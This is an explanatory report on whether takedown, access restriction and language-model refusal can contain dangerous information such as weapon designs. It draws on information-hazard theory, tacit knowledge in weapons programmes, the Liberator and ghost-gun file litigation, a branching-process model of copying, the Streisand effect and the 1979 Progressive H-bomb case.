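# Whether Takedown Can Contain Published Dangerous Information, and What Changes When Language Models Generate It

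## What dangerous information is, and the ways to limit it

Dangerous information is true information that materially helps someone cause serious harm, such as a working weapon design. Governments, courts and companies have a few ways to attempt containment, which means keeping such information from people who would misuse it. Takedown removes a specific published item from one place, by court order, at a company's request or by the host's own decision. Access restriction gives information only to people who meet a condition, such as having a verified identity or belonging to a profession. Refusal came with language models, which are programs that compose text in response to requests. The model or the filters around it withhold some or all of what a person asked for. How well these methods work depends on the kind of information, how many copies exist and what a reader needs besides the text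 to use it.

### Separating dangerous information from other unwanted material

This report counts only true information as dangerous, following Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". This category is much wider than weapon designs, and includes the result of a match that someone hopes to watch later and a secret that makes its holder a target. Dangerous information is the part of the category that somebody could use to cause serious harm.

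Bostrom sorts hazards by how the information is conveyed. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. The idea that fission could power a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and a demonstration that something is possible can be enough to start others working on it. An attention hazard arises when someone points out one potent possibility among many, even if every fact about it is already public, because this spares an adversary a long search. The other three modes matter less for weapon designs. They are template hazards, which come from imitating a role model or an organisation; signaling hazards, which come from what an act reveals about the person behind it; and evocation hazards, which come from the effect of a vivid presentation.

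A takedown order has to name a specific item, so it fits data hazards best. It fits idea hazards less well, because an idea can be stated in a sentence and repeated by anyone who remembers it. With attention hazards, the order can increase the danger. Bostrom notes that censored books often gain readers, and that an adversary who discovers an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden thing is valuable.

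Bostrom also sorts hazards by their effects, and two of his categories bear on weapons. An enemy hazard exists when information strengthens a particular opponent. A development hazard comes from progress in a whole field, whoever the opponents turn out to be. His main example is the physics that led to nuclear weapons. Takedown cannot remove a whole field of knowledge. He thinks the best response in many cases is to do nothing, and he warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

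Another philosopher, Vincent Müller (2006), argues for restriction in *Some Information Is too Dangerous to Be on the Internet*. He begins with the limits that legal systems already accept: privacy and trade secrets, defamation, some lies (such as fraud), material that might corrupt minors, and owned information such as copyrighted text. Most of these limits protect particular people. The objection to publishing disappears if the subject of a private photograph or the owner of a copyright consents, but nobody can give that kind of consent for a bomb manual.

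The aims of removal differ accordingly. *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services*, a UK proposal, would have search engines check their results for intimate images shared without consent. Partial removal is valuable here because the subject benefits whenever someone doesn't see the image. A copyright owner likewise benefits from each unpaid copy that disappears. With dangerous information, however, one copy may be enough if it reaches a capable and malicious reader. False claims can also be corrected, but correction does nothing against a weapon design that works. Such a design harms people who may never have heard of it, while offensive material harms the people who read it. This difference also affects how limits are justified. *Online harm free speech and the legal but harmful debate* treats limits on speech that may lead to physical harm as relatively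 uncontroversial, and limits on offensive speech as harder to defend.

Müller argues for his new category by supposing that somebody found a way to kill all life on Earth at once. Using it would be wrong whatever the purpose, so we want to prevent its use. Spreading the information is therefore also wrong, unless there is some further reason to spread it. The only such reason he can see is the principle that information should be free, which is what is in dispute. He admits that he has no argument to offer a reader who ranks freedom of information above everything that using the information might destroy.

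Müller recognises that information about poisons and bombs can have legitimate uses. If poison had been the only way to remove Hitler, using it might have been a duty. Society also needs doctors who know about poisons and technicians who know about bombs. For actual weapons, he therefore drops the claim that use is always wrong and argues that it is rarely right, so he would confine the information to a "select few" and not destroy it. He excludes political opinion from the category. In his view, Al Qaeda should have the right to a website for its views, but not for bomb-making guidelines.

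I think the weaker version is plausible, but it assumes that, in practice, restriction keeps the material in the right hands. Müller himself calls the problems of enforcement formidable.

### From publication to use

A document usually passes through four stages before it does harm: someone publishes it, others copy it, someone who wants it finds a copy, and that person uses it. Müller describes a case that covers most of these stages. *Radikal*, a German periodical that the authorities later outlawed, published information on how to sabotage train lines. In 2002 the national railway operator, Die Bahn, tried to stop two of its articles from spreading online. Its lawyers asked Google, AltaVista and Yahoo to remove links, and the companies complied. They also asked the Dutch provider XS4ALL to stop hosting the material, and Indymedia to remove links to mirror sites (complete copies kept elsewhere).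 Both refused, and Die Bahn took them to court in the Netherlands and won.

The railway thus acted against a host, the routes to copies and search results. These correspond to publication, copying and discovery, the stages at which takedown works. Takedown cannot remove a copy that a reader has already saved. Access restriction works earlier if the holder vets people before releasing anything, or at discovery if a site checks who its visitors are.

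A model can refuse when a person requests dangerous information. If the information is in an existing document, the request is a form of discovery. A model can also write instructions that nobody has published or copied, so the first two stages don't occur and the request is the first chance to intervene. The same person may return during use to ask why a step failed, and the model can refuse then too.

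"Contain" has three meanings that are easily confused. Erasure means that no copy remains where someone who would misuse it can get it. Delay means that the information arrives later, which gives defenders time to act. A software company might repair a flaw first, for example, or a government might notice a weapons programme. Friction means that the information can still be found, but finding it takes more time, skill, money or risk, so fewer people get as far as trying to misuse it.

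Müller shows why friction matters with his own example of what the security writer Bruce Schneier calls "technique propagation". A few specialists who can cheat coin-operated telephones are a small problem, but a program that lets every mobile phone owner call for free is a large one, even if the trick is no cleverer. A takedown that completely fails to erase information can still keep a technique from spreading beyond specialists, though it may achieve very little against a patient and well-funded group.

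### What written instructions leave out

Using a discovery can take skill as well as information. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) described tacit knowledge as "embodied in people rather than words, equations, or diagrams". People acquire it through practice, or by working beside somebody who already has it. Takedown can remove only explicit knowledge, which can be put into words or symbols that a stranger can store, copy and pass on.

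The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, underestimated how much work designing it would take. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in their summary for The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff.

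Later programmes had the same trouble even when they had the documents. Michael Aaron Dennis's historical survey, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, describes how the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, founded in 1952, failed in its first two nuclear tests despite having access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Its designers were also trying new materials and techniques, so missing skill was only part of the cause. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes a Soviet production site in Kazakhstan that received extensive protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon and still took five years to produce it. The staff closed the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute that had designed the weapon came to work alongside them, and adapting the process to the site took three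 further years.

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. In the terms above, the need for tacit knowledge causes delay and friction even when every document is public.

Researchers disagree about how long that protection lasts, partly because "tacit knowledge" covers both knowledge that no one has written down and skills that people cannot put into words. Alisa Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, describes how Iranian engineers lost many centrifuges before they discovered that technicians had assembled them with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat that unbalanced the machines. That knowledge was unwritten, but once the engineers had found the cause, they could have explained it in a sentence. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation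 AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and that language models can put many of the elements of success into words. Their evidence includes dialogues in which three models from 2024 gave what Brent and McKelvey judged to be accurate guidance on a virology task. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies to arguments of this kind that such guidance is still explicit information, that a novice cannot tell where it is wrong, and that some skills are unconscious even in the people who have them.

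Each side has a point about a different part of tacit knowledge. What counts as tacit can also change. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) presents evidence that models can find patterns in experts' decisions and turn them into steps for novices, although hand movements, unlike decisions, mostly leave no record. Equipment can also replace skill. Dennis recalls that PCR, a standard method for copying DNA, once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, but laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it.

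### Known files and newly composed text

Takedown at scale relies on recognising a file that somebody has already identified. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, explains the usual method, called hash matching. A hash function computes a short identifier, the hash, from a file, and the same file always yields the same hash. A service computes the hash of each upload and compares it with a database of hashes of known material, so it does not need to keep the harmful originals.

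There are two kinds of hash. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, because changing one character in a text produces a completely different hash. A perceptual hash gives similar results for files that look similar. In Ofcom's simplified example, perceptual hashing turns a picture grey, shrinks it, divides it into a grid of 25 squares and writes a 1 or a 0 for each square according to its brightness relative to the average. The service then measures the distance *d* between two hashes and declares a match if *d* is no greater than a chosen threshold, *ε*. Raising *ε* catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures.

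Neither kind of hash identifies what a file shows or says. Two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not. A reworded manual has a different cryptographic hash from the original, so the two won't match. Hash matching works for material that people have already found and listed, but a newly written text has no entry to match.

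Language models produce text of that sort. During training, a program splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model repeatedly predicts the next token from those before it. After each batch of predictions, the program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more probable. Over many adjustments, the weights come to reflect grammar, facts and common ways of explaining things. Developers then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, which also produces much of its tendency to refuse requests. The trained model can reproduce some passages that appeared often in its training text, but it is not a library of documents. Its inner workings are hard to inspect, as *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

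When a person types a request, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Many current systems also write out intermediate reasoning or search the web before answering. The answer can therefore combine things the model learned from thousands of sources, in an order and wording found in none of them. A wrong answer can read as smoothly as a correct one. Deleting a source page after training does not change the model's weights.

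### Three test cases

A chemistry textbook falls outside the definition, even though its contents are true and a bomb-maker might well own one. "Materially" implies a comparison, and the book adds little to what any other textbook would have told the same reader. It also leaves him to choose a harmful project and do all the planning. The danger of a text depends partly on who reads it, since a single hint beyond the textbook could materially help a trained chemist.

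A bomb manual counts as dangerous information if its instructions work. It selects the relevant steps from general chemistry, puts them in order and draws the reader's attention to them, so it is both a data hazard and an attention hazard. A manual with serious errors is false information and may injure mainly the person who follows it. But a host that receives a complaint can hardly test the recipe, so hosts will remove some manuals that don't work.

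The printable gun file is the hardest of the three, because a machine may read it instead of a person. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, describes files that allow anyone with a 3D printer to make a working single-shot plastic pistol. Only some of the publisher's files are ready for a printer to execute. Others are harmless plain text about federal firearms law, so the definition has to apply file by file. The court drew a related distinction, holding that the First Amendment, the US guarantee of free speech, does not cover "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". It did not decide whether these files are that kind of code, because the complaint gave too few facts about them.

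Müller counts as information only what could become a person's knowledge, which may not cover a printer file that can be used without anyone understanding it. Bostrom's wording, information that may enable an agent to cause harm, does cover the file and is the better guide. The printer does some of the skilled work that a written manual leaves to its reader, so someone who finds the file needs less tacit knowledge to use it. Using the file is not always wrong. The New Jersey law behind the case allows distribution to registered or licensed manufacturers, which makes it an access restriction of the kind Müller recommends.

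## Why removed files survive

The pistol in the New Jersey case is the Liberator. Its files still circulate thirteen years after the US government first asked its publisher to withdraw them, which makes it a good case for studying how files survive removal.

### From the Liberator to the New Jersey law

Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes gun designs, put the Liberator's files online in early May 2013. Within days the State Department, which then controlled exports of this kind of weapons data, asked the company to take the files down while officials considered whether posting them where foreigners could download them counted as exporting without a licence. The company complied, but by its own count people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days, and copies had appeared on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing index. The site directs users to one another's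 computers and doesn't hold the files itself, so nobody could delete the copies by writing to a single host.

In 2015 the company sued the department, arguing that the restriction violated its right to free speech. It failed to get a temporary order allowing publication during the case, but in 2018 the government settled and agreed to let it publish. The company later claimed that the department broke this agreement, according to its Supreme Court filing (Defense Distributed, 2026). A group of states sued to stop the release. On 31 July 2018, the day before the planned publication, Judge Robert Lasnik issued a restraining order, and on 27 August he extended the block, as Vanian reported in *3D-Printed Gun Blueprints Aren’t Allowed Online, Federal Judge Rules* (2018). Lasnik's order bound the federal government, not everyone who had a copy, so it was narrower than that headline suggests. It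 kept the export rules in force, and those rules did not stop the company from mailing the files to a customer inside the United States.

The Trump administration tried again by moving control of the files to the Commerce Department. Judge Richard Jones blocked that attempt too, as the Washington State Office of the Attorney General announced. An appeals court lifted his order in 2021 because it found that Congress had given judges no power to review the transfer.

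In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue under state law unless the company stopped publishing the files for use by the state's residents. According to Krause, the company took the files off its website by 31 July, then mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards from August to November. In November the state legislature passed a law that bans distributing such files to anyone in New Jersey except registered or licensed manufacturers. The ban applies to distribution "by any means", which covers the post as well as the internet.

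The company went back to publishing online in 2020, but it now refuses visitors from outside the United States and people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. New Jersey therefore changed how the original publisher behaves. However, the screening does not affect copies that other people made in 2013, and an order against a website cannot reach the copies the company mailed on drives in 2018.

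### When code counts as speech

The company also challenged the New Jersey law, and the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the company on 12 February 2026. The company had relied on three appeals court decisions from about 25 years earlier, which lawyers often cite for the idea that "code is speech". Two were about professors who wanted to publish encryption programs, and the third was about software that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs.

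In one of the encryption cases, the Sixth Circuit compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. Krause rejects the comparison, reasoning that playing or composing music is always expressive, while code can make a machine do something without conveying an idea to anybody. She considers navigational charts a closer match, since they convey information but courts have treated them as technical tools.

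Under the Third Circuit's test, a judge has to look at the particular code and the particular use that the law restricts. The judge asks:

- what kind of code it is, for example whether humans can read it or only machines can;
- how the writer or user interacts with it;
- who is communicating with whom, such as one programmer with another, or a person with a printer;
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, to express an idea or both;
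- what, if anything, it communicates.

A party that claims First Amendment protection has to supply the facts that support its claim. Defense Distributed asserted that every file had artistic and political value, but it declined the trial judge's invitation to add the missing facts to its complaint, so the appeals court upheld the dismissal.

Even if code passes the test and counts as speech, the government can regulate it if it has a good enough reason. In the DVD case, the court accepted that the software was speech but upheld the restriction because the law targeted what the software did. A publisher who showed that engineers use gun files to exchange ideas might therefore get further than Defense Distributed did and still lose.

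On 10 April, the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case, which left the February ruling standing unless the Supreme Court takes it up (Knapp, 2026). Defense Distributed asked for that review in August. The first question in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) is whether the case belonged in New Jersey at all. The company had sued in Texas, where a judge transferred the claims to New Jersey. The appeals court for Texas later held that he should not have done so, but the New Jersey court declined to send them back. The second question is the status of code, according to Josh C in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*. The justices could therefore hear the case and still leave the speech question open.

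In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), New Jersey at first chose not to respond to the petition for review, and the Court then requested a response. The state filed a brief opposing review on 25 November 2026, which is the latest entry on the docket. The Court has not yet decided whether to hear the case.

### California's suit

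On 6 February 2026, California and the city of San Francisco sued over a larger collection of files. The defendants are the Gatalog Foundation, a company named CTRLPEW and three men connected with them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of distributing files for more than 150 designs of guns and illegal accessories. California has banned distributing such files to most unlicensed people since 2023, and promoting or facilitating unlicensed gun-making since January 2026.

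The state's evidence includes downloads by an analyst in the Attorney General's office, who used a computer with a Californian internet address. The analyst downloaded more than 200 files in June 2024, returned for new designs in March 2025, and downloaded everything again in January 2026, by then more than 240 files. The analyst never had to show a manufacturer's licence. Investigators then printed a pistol frame from one of the designs, and a firearms specialist combined it with commercially available parts to make a working gun, all in about one working day.

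These are allegations, and no court has ruled on whether the defendants broke the law. But if the account of the downloads is accurate, the 2023 ban had not made the files hard to get in California. The test build is weaker evidence about what novices can do, since a specialist did the assembly. CalMatters' *California sues websites that publish blueprints for 3D printer ghost guns* (2026) reports that the suit also cites the 2024 arrest of a 14-year-old boy in Santa Rosa who used a 3D printer to make several firearms.

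The suit's most striking numbers cover much more than printed guns. In 2015, California police recovered 26 "ghost guns", privately made guns without serial numbers. From 2021 to 2025, they recovered an average of more than 11,000 a year. People have traditionally made them from kits and unfinished metal or plastic parts. The totals for 2024 and 2025 also include auto-sears, small devices that make a gun fire automatically, but CalMatters doesn't mention this when it reports the figure. San Francisco police recovered hundreds of ghost guns between 2022 and 2025, but only about 40 guns with printed components.

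Printing may become more common if kits become harder to buy. The Attorney General argues that a federal rule requiring serial numbers and background checks for kits has made printing more attractive. But a judge held that rule unconstitutional in August 2026, according to The Daily Record's *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, judge rules* (2026).

### How copying outruns removal

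In each of these cases the authorities dealt with a publisher they could identify, while other people were free to copy the files. A simple mathematical model called a branching process shows when such copying defeats removal. One of its early uses was to work out how surnames die out.

Suppose someone posts a file and other people post copies before the host removes the original. Each copy can lead to more copies before it is removed too. Assume the number of new copies each one leads to follows a Poisson distribution with average *m*, the standard description of events that happen independently at a steady rate. The chance that a copy leads to no new ones is e^(−*m*), or about 0.22 for *m* = 1.5.

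A line of copies can also die out later, after a few rounds of reposting. Let *q* be the probability that the line from one copy eventually ends. If that copy leads to *k* new ones, all *k* of their lines have to end as well, which happens with probability *q* to the power *k*. Averaging over the possible values of *k* gives

*q* = e^(−*m*(1 − *q*)).

The answer is the smallest solution between 0 and 1. You can find it by starting with *q* = 0 on the right-hand side, calculating the left, and repeatedly feeding the result back in. With *m* = 1.5, the first four results are 0.22, 0.31, 0.36 and 0.38, which are the chances that the line has ended after one, two, three and four rounds. The results settle at about 0.42.

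A single copy and its descendants have a 0.417 chance of vanishing, even though copying outpaces removal. With ten independent copies, the chance that all ten lines end is 0.417 to the tenth power, or roughly one in 6,000. If one in a thousand of the Liberator's 100,000 downloads had led to a repost, there would have been a hundred lines, and the chance of losing all of them would have been about 1 in 10^38. The average of 1.5 new copies per copy is only an illustration, but any average clearly above one gives a similar result with enough starting copies.

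If each removal leads to fewer than one new copy on average (*m* < 1), every line of copies is certain to die out eventually, though it may take a while. With *m* = 0.8 and 1,000 public copies at the start, the expected number remaining falls below one after 31 rounds, or about seven months if a round takes a week.

Whether *m* exceeds the threshold also depends on how quickly hosts remove copies. If people repost a file *r* times a week from each copy, and each copy stays up for *t* weeks, then *m* = *rt*. With 0.75 reposts a week and two weeks before removal, *m* is 1.5 and the file will probably survive. If hosts remove each copy after one week, *m* is 0.75 and the file eventually disappears from public view. A modest improvement in speed can therefore make a large difference when *m* is near the threshold, but almost none when it is far away.

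The model assumes that somebody eventually finds and removes every public copy, that *m* stays constant, and that each line develops independently. Interest in a file usually fades, which lowers *m* without any takedown. Copies are also less independent than the model assumes. If all ten are on the same platform, one decision by that platform can remove them together, and the figure of 0.00016 no longer applies.

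Under the Poisson distribution, every copy also has the same chance of leading to others, but in practice a few enthusiasts may do most of the reposting. Suppose that nine copies in ten lead to no new copies and the tenth leads to fifteen. The average is still 1.5, but the line from a single copy now ends with probability 0.94, and ten lines all end with a probability of about 0.53. The file's survival then depends heavily on a few prolific distributors, and legal action against them could matter a great deal.

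Offline copies are a more serious obstacle to erasure. In the model, a line ends when no public copy remains, but people who downloaded the file still have it on their own drives and can repost it years later. Suppose takedown is working well, with *m* at 0.5, and someone reposts the file from a drive once every ten rounds on average. The number of public copies then settles at an average of 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2 instead of zero. The file is absent most of the time but keeps coming back. Even this partial removal can make the file harder to find on a given day. Offline copies cause the same problem when a developer withdraws model weights that people have already downloaded.

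The Gatalog Foundation seems to have planned for its files to survive offline. The California Attorney General quotes its stated aim that approved files should "live forever", so that a stranger who finds them later can still use them. A design can also return without any surviving copy if someone works it out again, as happened with the principles of the hydrogen bomb.

### When suppression draws attention

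Takedown shortens the time *t* that a copy stays up, but it can also raise the rate *r* at which people repost it. When an attempt to suppress information makes more people seek it out or spread it, this is called the Streisand effect. The journalist Mike Masnick named it after the singer Barbra Streisand, who in 2003 sued a photographer for including her house in a collection of aerial pictures of the Californian coast. The picture had only six downloads before the suit, two of them by her lawyers. Over the next month, several hundred thousand people visited the site hosting it.

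In the model, suppression backfires if publicity increases the reposting rate *r* by a larger factor than removal reduces *t*, the time that copies stay up. For example, halving *t* achieves nothing if news of the removal doubles *r*.

A dispute over a DVD key in 2007 is probably the clearest example. The Advanced Access Content System was the copy protection on high-definition film discs, and one of its secret keys was a number short enough to fit on a single line. Somebody posted the number on a specialist forum in February 2007, where few outsiders noticed it. In April the body that licensed the system began sending legal demands to remove it. Digg, a news site where users voted stories up or down, deleted posts containing the number, and on 1 May its users filled the front page with it. That evening Digg's founder announced that the site would stop deleting the posts, even if this meant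 a lawsuit. Within days, people were singing the number and printing it on T-shirts, and a Google search for it returned hundreds of thousands of pages.

The contrast between February and May supports the Streisand explanation, because the number was the same in both months. Most of the people who reposted it could not have used it to copy a disc and were protesting its removal. But the key was unusually easy to spread because anyone could type it from memory, while a printable gun is a set of large files that has to arrive intact. The licensing body could also switch to a new key for future discs, and no such remedy exists for a weapon design.

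In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied a much larger act of suppression, China's blocking of Instagram in September 2014 during protests in Hong Kong. Using records of millions of actions by social media users before and after the block, they found that it led millions of people to get virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a connection through another country. With a VPN, people could also reach sites that China had blocked for years. They joined Twitter and Facebook, read blocked political pages on Wikipedia and followed Chinese activists.

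This mechanism differs slightly from the Streisand effect, in which people seek out information because someone tried to hide it. The new readers wanted their photographs back, and the tool they used to get them also opened everything else the government had blocked, including political pages. The protests might have made people curious about politics even without a block, which complicates a before-and-after comparison. Hobbs and Roberts reply that the newcomers had shown little interest in politics beforehand. The block did work against part of its audience, since many Instagram users gave up on the service.

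The most useful comparison in their study is between Instagram and the sites that were already blocked. Many of the same people had done nothing for years about the blocks on Facebook and Twitter, because they had no habit of using those sites and no friends on them. Suppression seems to draw attention when it suddenly takes away something many people already use, or when it starts a public dispute in which reposting is an easy way to take sides. It tends to pass unnoticed when few people knew about the item, when the removal is quiet or gradual, and when a close substitute is available.

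Even this is hard to establish from famous cases. They exaggerate how often suppression backfires, because public failures get reported and most people never notice a takedown that worked.

The Liberator is a less certain example than it first appears. The 100,000 downloads came before the State Department's letter, so the letter cannot have caused them. The news that somebody had printed a working gun drew people at first. The letter may have encouraged the copying that followed, but the download count doesn't show how much of it would have happened anyway.

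### Whether liability reduces new designs

Even if the old files survive, the threat of a lawsuit may discourage people from publishing new ones. There is some evidence of this in California's case. CTRLPEW filed its own suit within days, and Bloomberg Government's *Bonta ‘Ghost Gun’ Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026) reported its claim that the state was unlawfully chilling its speech. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in a federal court in Florida, lists CTRLPEW and four other plaintiffs, including Alexander Holladay, a gun designer who manages the company. They are suing both officials who brought the California case.

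According to AmmoLand's *CTRLPEW Expands Federal Lawsuit, Accuses California Of Policing 3D Gun Speech*, Holladay has stopped publishing new designs because he fears liability. The plaintiffs have an interest in saying so, since they need to show that the law is harming them, but the claim is plausible. California is seeking $25,000 from each defendant for each violation of either of the two main laws. It has also asked for a preliminary injunction that, AmmoLand reports, would extend to outside platforms and hosts.

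The state's own downloads suggest that a ban without enforcement had a much weaker effect. The collection grew from more than 200 files in June 2024 to more than 240 in January 2026, while the 2023 law was in force. People who can be identified and have something to lose do seem to respond when a state pursues them directly. Holladay, if his account is true, stopped only after California named him in a lawsuit and asked for money. Defense Distributed also responded to direct state threats, first by taking its files offline and later by screening its visitors.

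Holladay is also only one of many designers. The Attorney General attributes six designs in a collection of over 150 to him, two to another defendant and more than 20 to the third. Most of the designs therefore came from other people, some of whom may be anonymous or live where an American court cannot easily reach them.

The organisation may be harder to replace than any one designer. The Attorney General says that users test draft files, other people verify them, and the group's leaders approve the final package. Without this process, designers could still post their work elsewhere, but a stranger would have more trouble telling a reliable design from a faulty one. An injunction that only broke up the testing could therefore reduce the supply of new working designs, even if the number of files stayed the same.

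Liability also affects people who break no law. AmmoLand describes a Florida resident who lawfully made a gun from the published files and now cannot get Holladay's improved part to repair it, and a licensed manufacturer that cannot use his new designs. California's ban exempts federally licensed manufacturers, but that does not help them if the designer has stopped publishing.

So far, the evidence that liability reduces new designs is mainly one designer's claim about himself. A better test would count new designs from every source, not just Gatalog, before and after February 2026, and check how many work.

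## Secrets rebuilt from public sources

Somebody else may work out the same design even if the original designer stops publishing and every copy of his files disappears. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine from describing how a hydrogen bomb works. It kept the article out of print for six months, but the secret still came out because other people could piece together much the same account.

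### The article and the born-secret rule

The Progressive was a left-leaning monthly magazine from Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had taken only a few science courses at university, for an article on government secrecy. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) recounts that he spent six months reading, visiting weapons plants and museums, and interviewing officials. DeVolpi, Marsh and their two colleagues were physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, a government laboratory that doesn't design weapons, and they supported the magazine in the case.

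In *The Holocaust Bomb*, Morland (1999) recalls that he first wanted a diagram for a slide show, with each part of the bomb marked with its manufacturer's logo. Then he read in a book by a former weapons-laboratory director that the central idea was still secret. He collected encyclopedia articles on the subject and noticed that their explanations disagreed, though some of them might be right. He filled in the gaps in a few months.

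The editors sent drafts to outside reviewers, and one draft reached a political scientist at MIT, who handed it to the Department of Energy. The editors then submitted the article themselves and asked the department to check its accuracy. Officials replied that some passages contained secret data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and on 8 March 1979 the government sued.

The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, except what the government has declassified. The definition does not depend on where the data came from, so on the government's reading, a private citizen can create a secret using only library books. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The Act forbids anyone to disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will injure the United States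 or give a foreign nation an advantage. It also lets the government ask a court to prevent the disclosure.

### Judge Warren's reasons

American courts presume that prior restraints, orders that stop a publication in advance, are unconstitutional. The Supreme Court recognised a narrow exception in 1931, giving the sailing dates of troopships in wartime as an example. In 1971 it refused to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War.

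In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren nevertheless granted a preliminary injunction, which would have lasted until a full trial. He found concepts in the article that he could not find in the public literature. The witness who most impressed him was Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the original hydrogen bomb. Warren added that even where the facts were public, Morland had needed skill to recognise the relevant ones and guess correctly.

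Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many talented scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country move faster by sparing it "blind alleys". He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s who overlooked an elementary point about chain reactions, an oversight that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

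He distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers because those documents were historical, the government had shown little danger from them beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute covered them. He also saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

His last argument was that the two possible mistakes carried a "disparity of risk". Wrongly refusing the injunction "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", while wrongly granting it would damage the freedom of the press, but people can repeal bad laws and correct a judge's errors.

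Warren first offered both sides a panel of five mediators, but the magazine rejected the offer. According to a newspaper report of the time, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, he also ordered the magazine to account for every copy of the article and to keep all notes and tape recordings of restricted information in a safe place.

### Two letters

During the case, the four Argonne physicists wrote to Senator John Glenn, who chaired a subcommittee on nuclear proliferation. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* describes their letter as a list of published sources that revealed the secret. DeVolpi and colleagues themselves emphasize their complaint that government officials had confirmed Morland's description as essentially correct in public affidavits. Nobody could have learned this from the published sources alone. Glenn's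 committee eventually passed the letter to the Department of Energy for comment, and the department classified it. The Daily Californian, a student newspaper at Berkeley, defied a government order and printed the letter.

The second letter, which ended the case, came from Charles Hansen, a 32-year-old computer programmer in California. As a hobby, Hansen ran a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information. He sent the entries to the Department of Energy for clearance, and the first one it classified would win. Without having seen Morland's description, he pieced together his own design from his reading and the entries, and described it in the 18-page letter, addressed to Senator Charles Percy. He wanted to show how much an amateur could deduce, and to ask why the government had not prosecuted some prominent insiders who, he claimed, had revealed secrets.

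The department classified this letter too, and a court barred the Daily Californian from printing it. But the Madison Press Connection, a newspaper in The Progressive's home city, published it in full on 16 September. The government dropped its case against The Progressive the next day, Babcock and O'Toole (1979) reported in *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*. It gave up its restraint on the Daily Californian at the same time, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*.

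The Progressive printed Morland's article unaltered in its November issue. The government had withdrawn its case days after the appeals court heard arguments, so the court never ruled on whether the born-secret rule was constitutional.

### Escaped copies and second authors

A restraint on publication can fail because a copy leaks or because somebody else works out the same thing. Collecting every copy prevents a leak, and an early enough injunction leaves no public copies to repost. Warren's order prevented leaks fairly well, since Morland's article stayed out of print until the government dropped its case.

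Collecting copies of a document does not stop someone else from writing down the same information independently. Warren's temporary order in March bound the defendants in the magazine's case, their employees and their agents, and Hansen was none of these. By the time the government knew about his letter and could ask for another order, he had already written it, without needing a copy of Morland's article.

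Restraining one author can do little to protect a secret that several people are trying to work out. Suppose *n* people are trying, and each has an independent chance *p* of succeeding and publishing within a year. The chance that nobody does is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With ten people and *p* = 0.1, this is 0.35. An injunction against one of them raises it only to 0.39. If news of the injunction then persuades twenty more people to try, the chance falls to about 0.05.

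The independence assumption is doubtful here because everyone works from the same literature. If a crucial idea is missing from the public record and too hard to deduce, they will all fail. Warren concluded that vital concepts were missing, but an unpublished idea may still be deducible. He mentioned the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in Life magazine. Warren used the example to show that unusual skill can produce knowledge that is not obvious to others, but it also shows why secrecy is unreliable against people with that skill.

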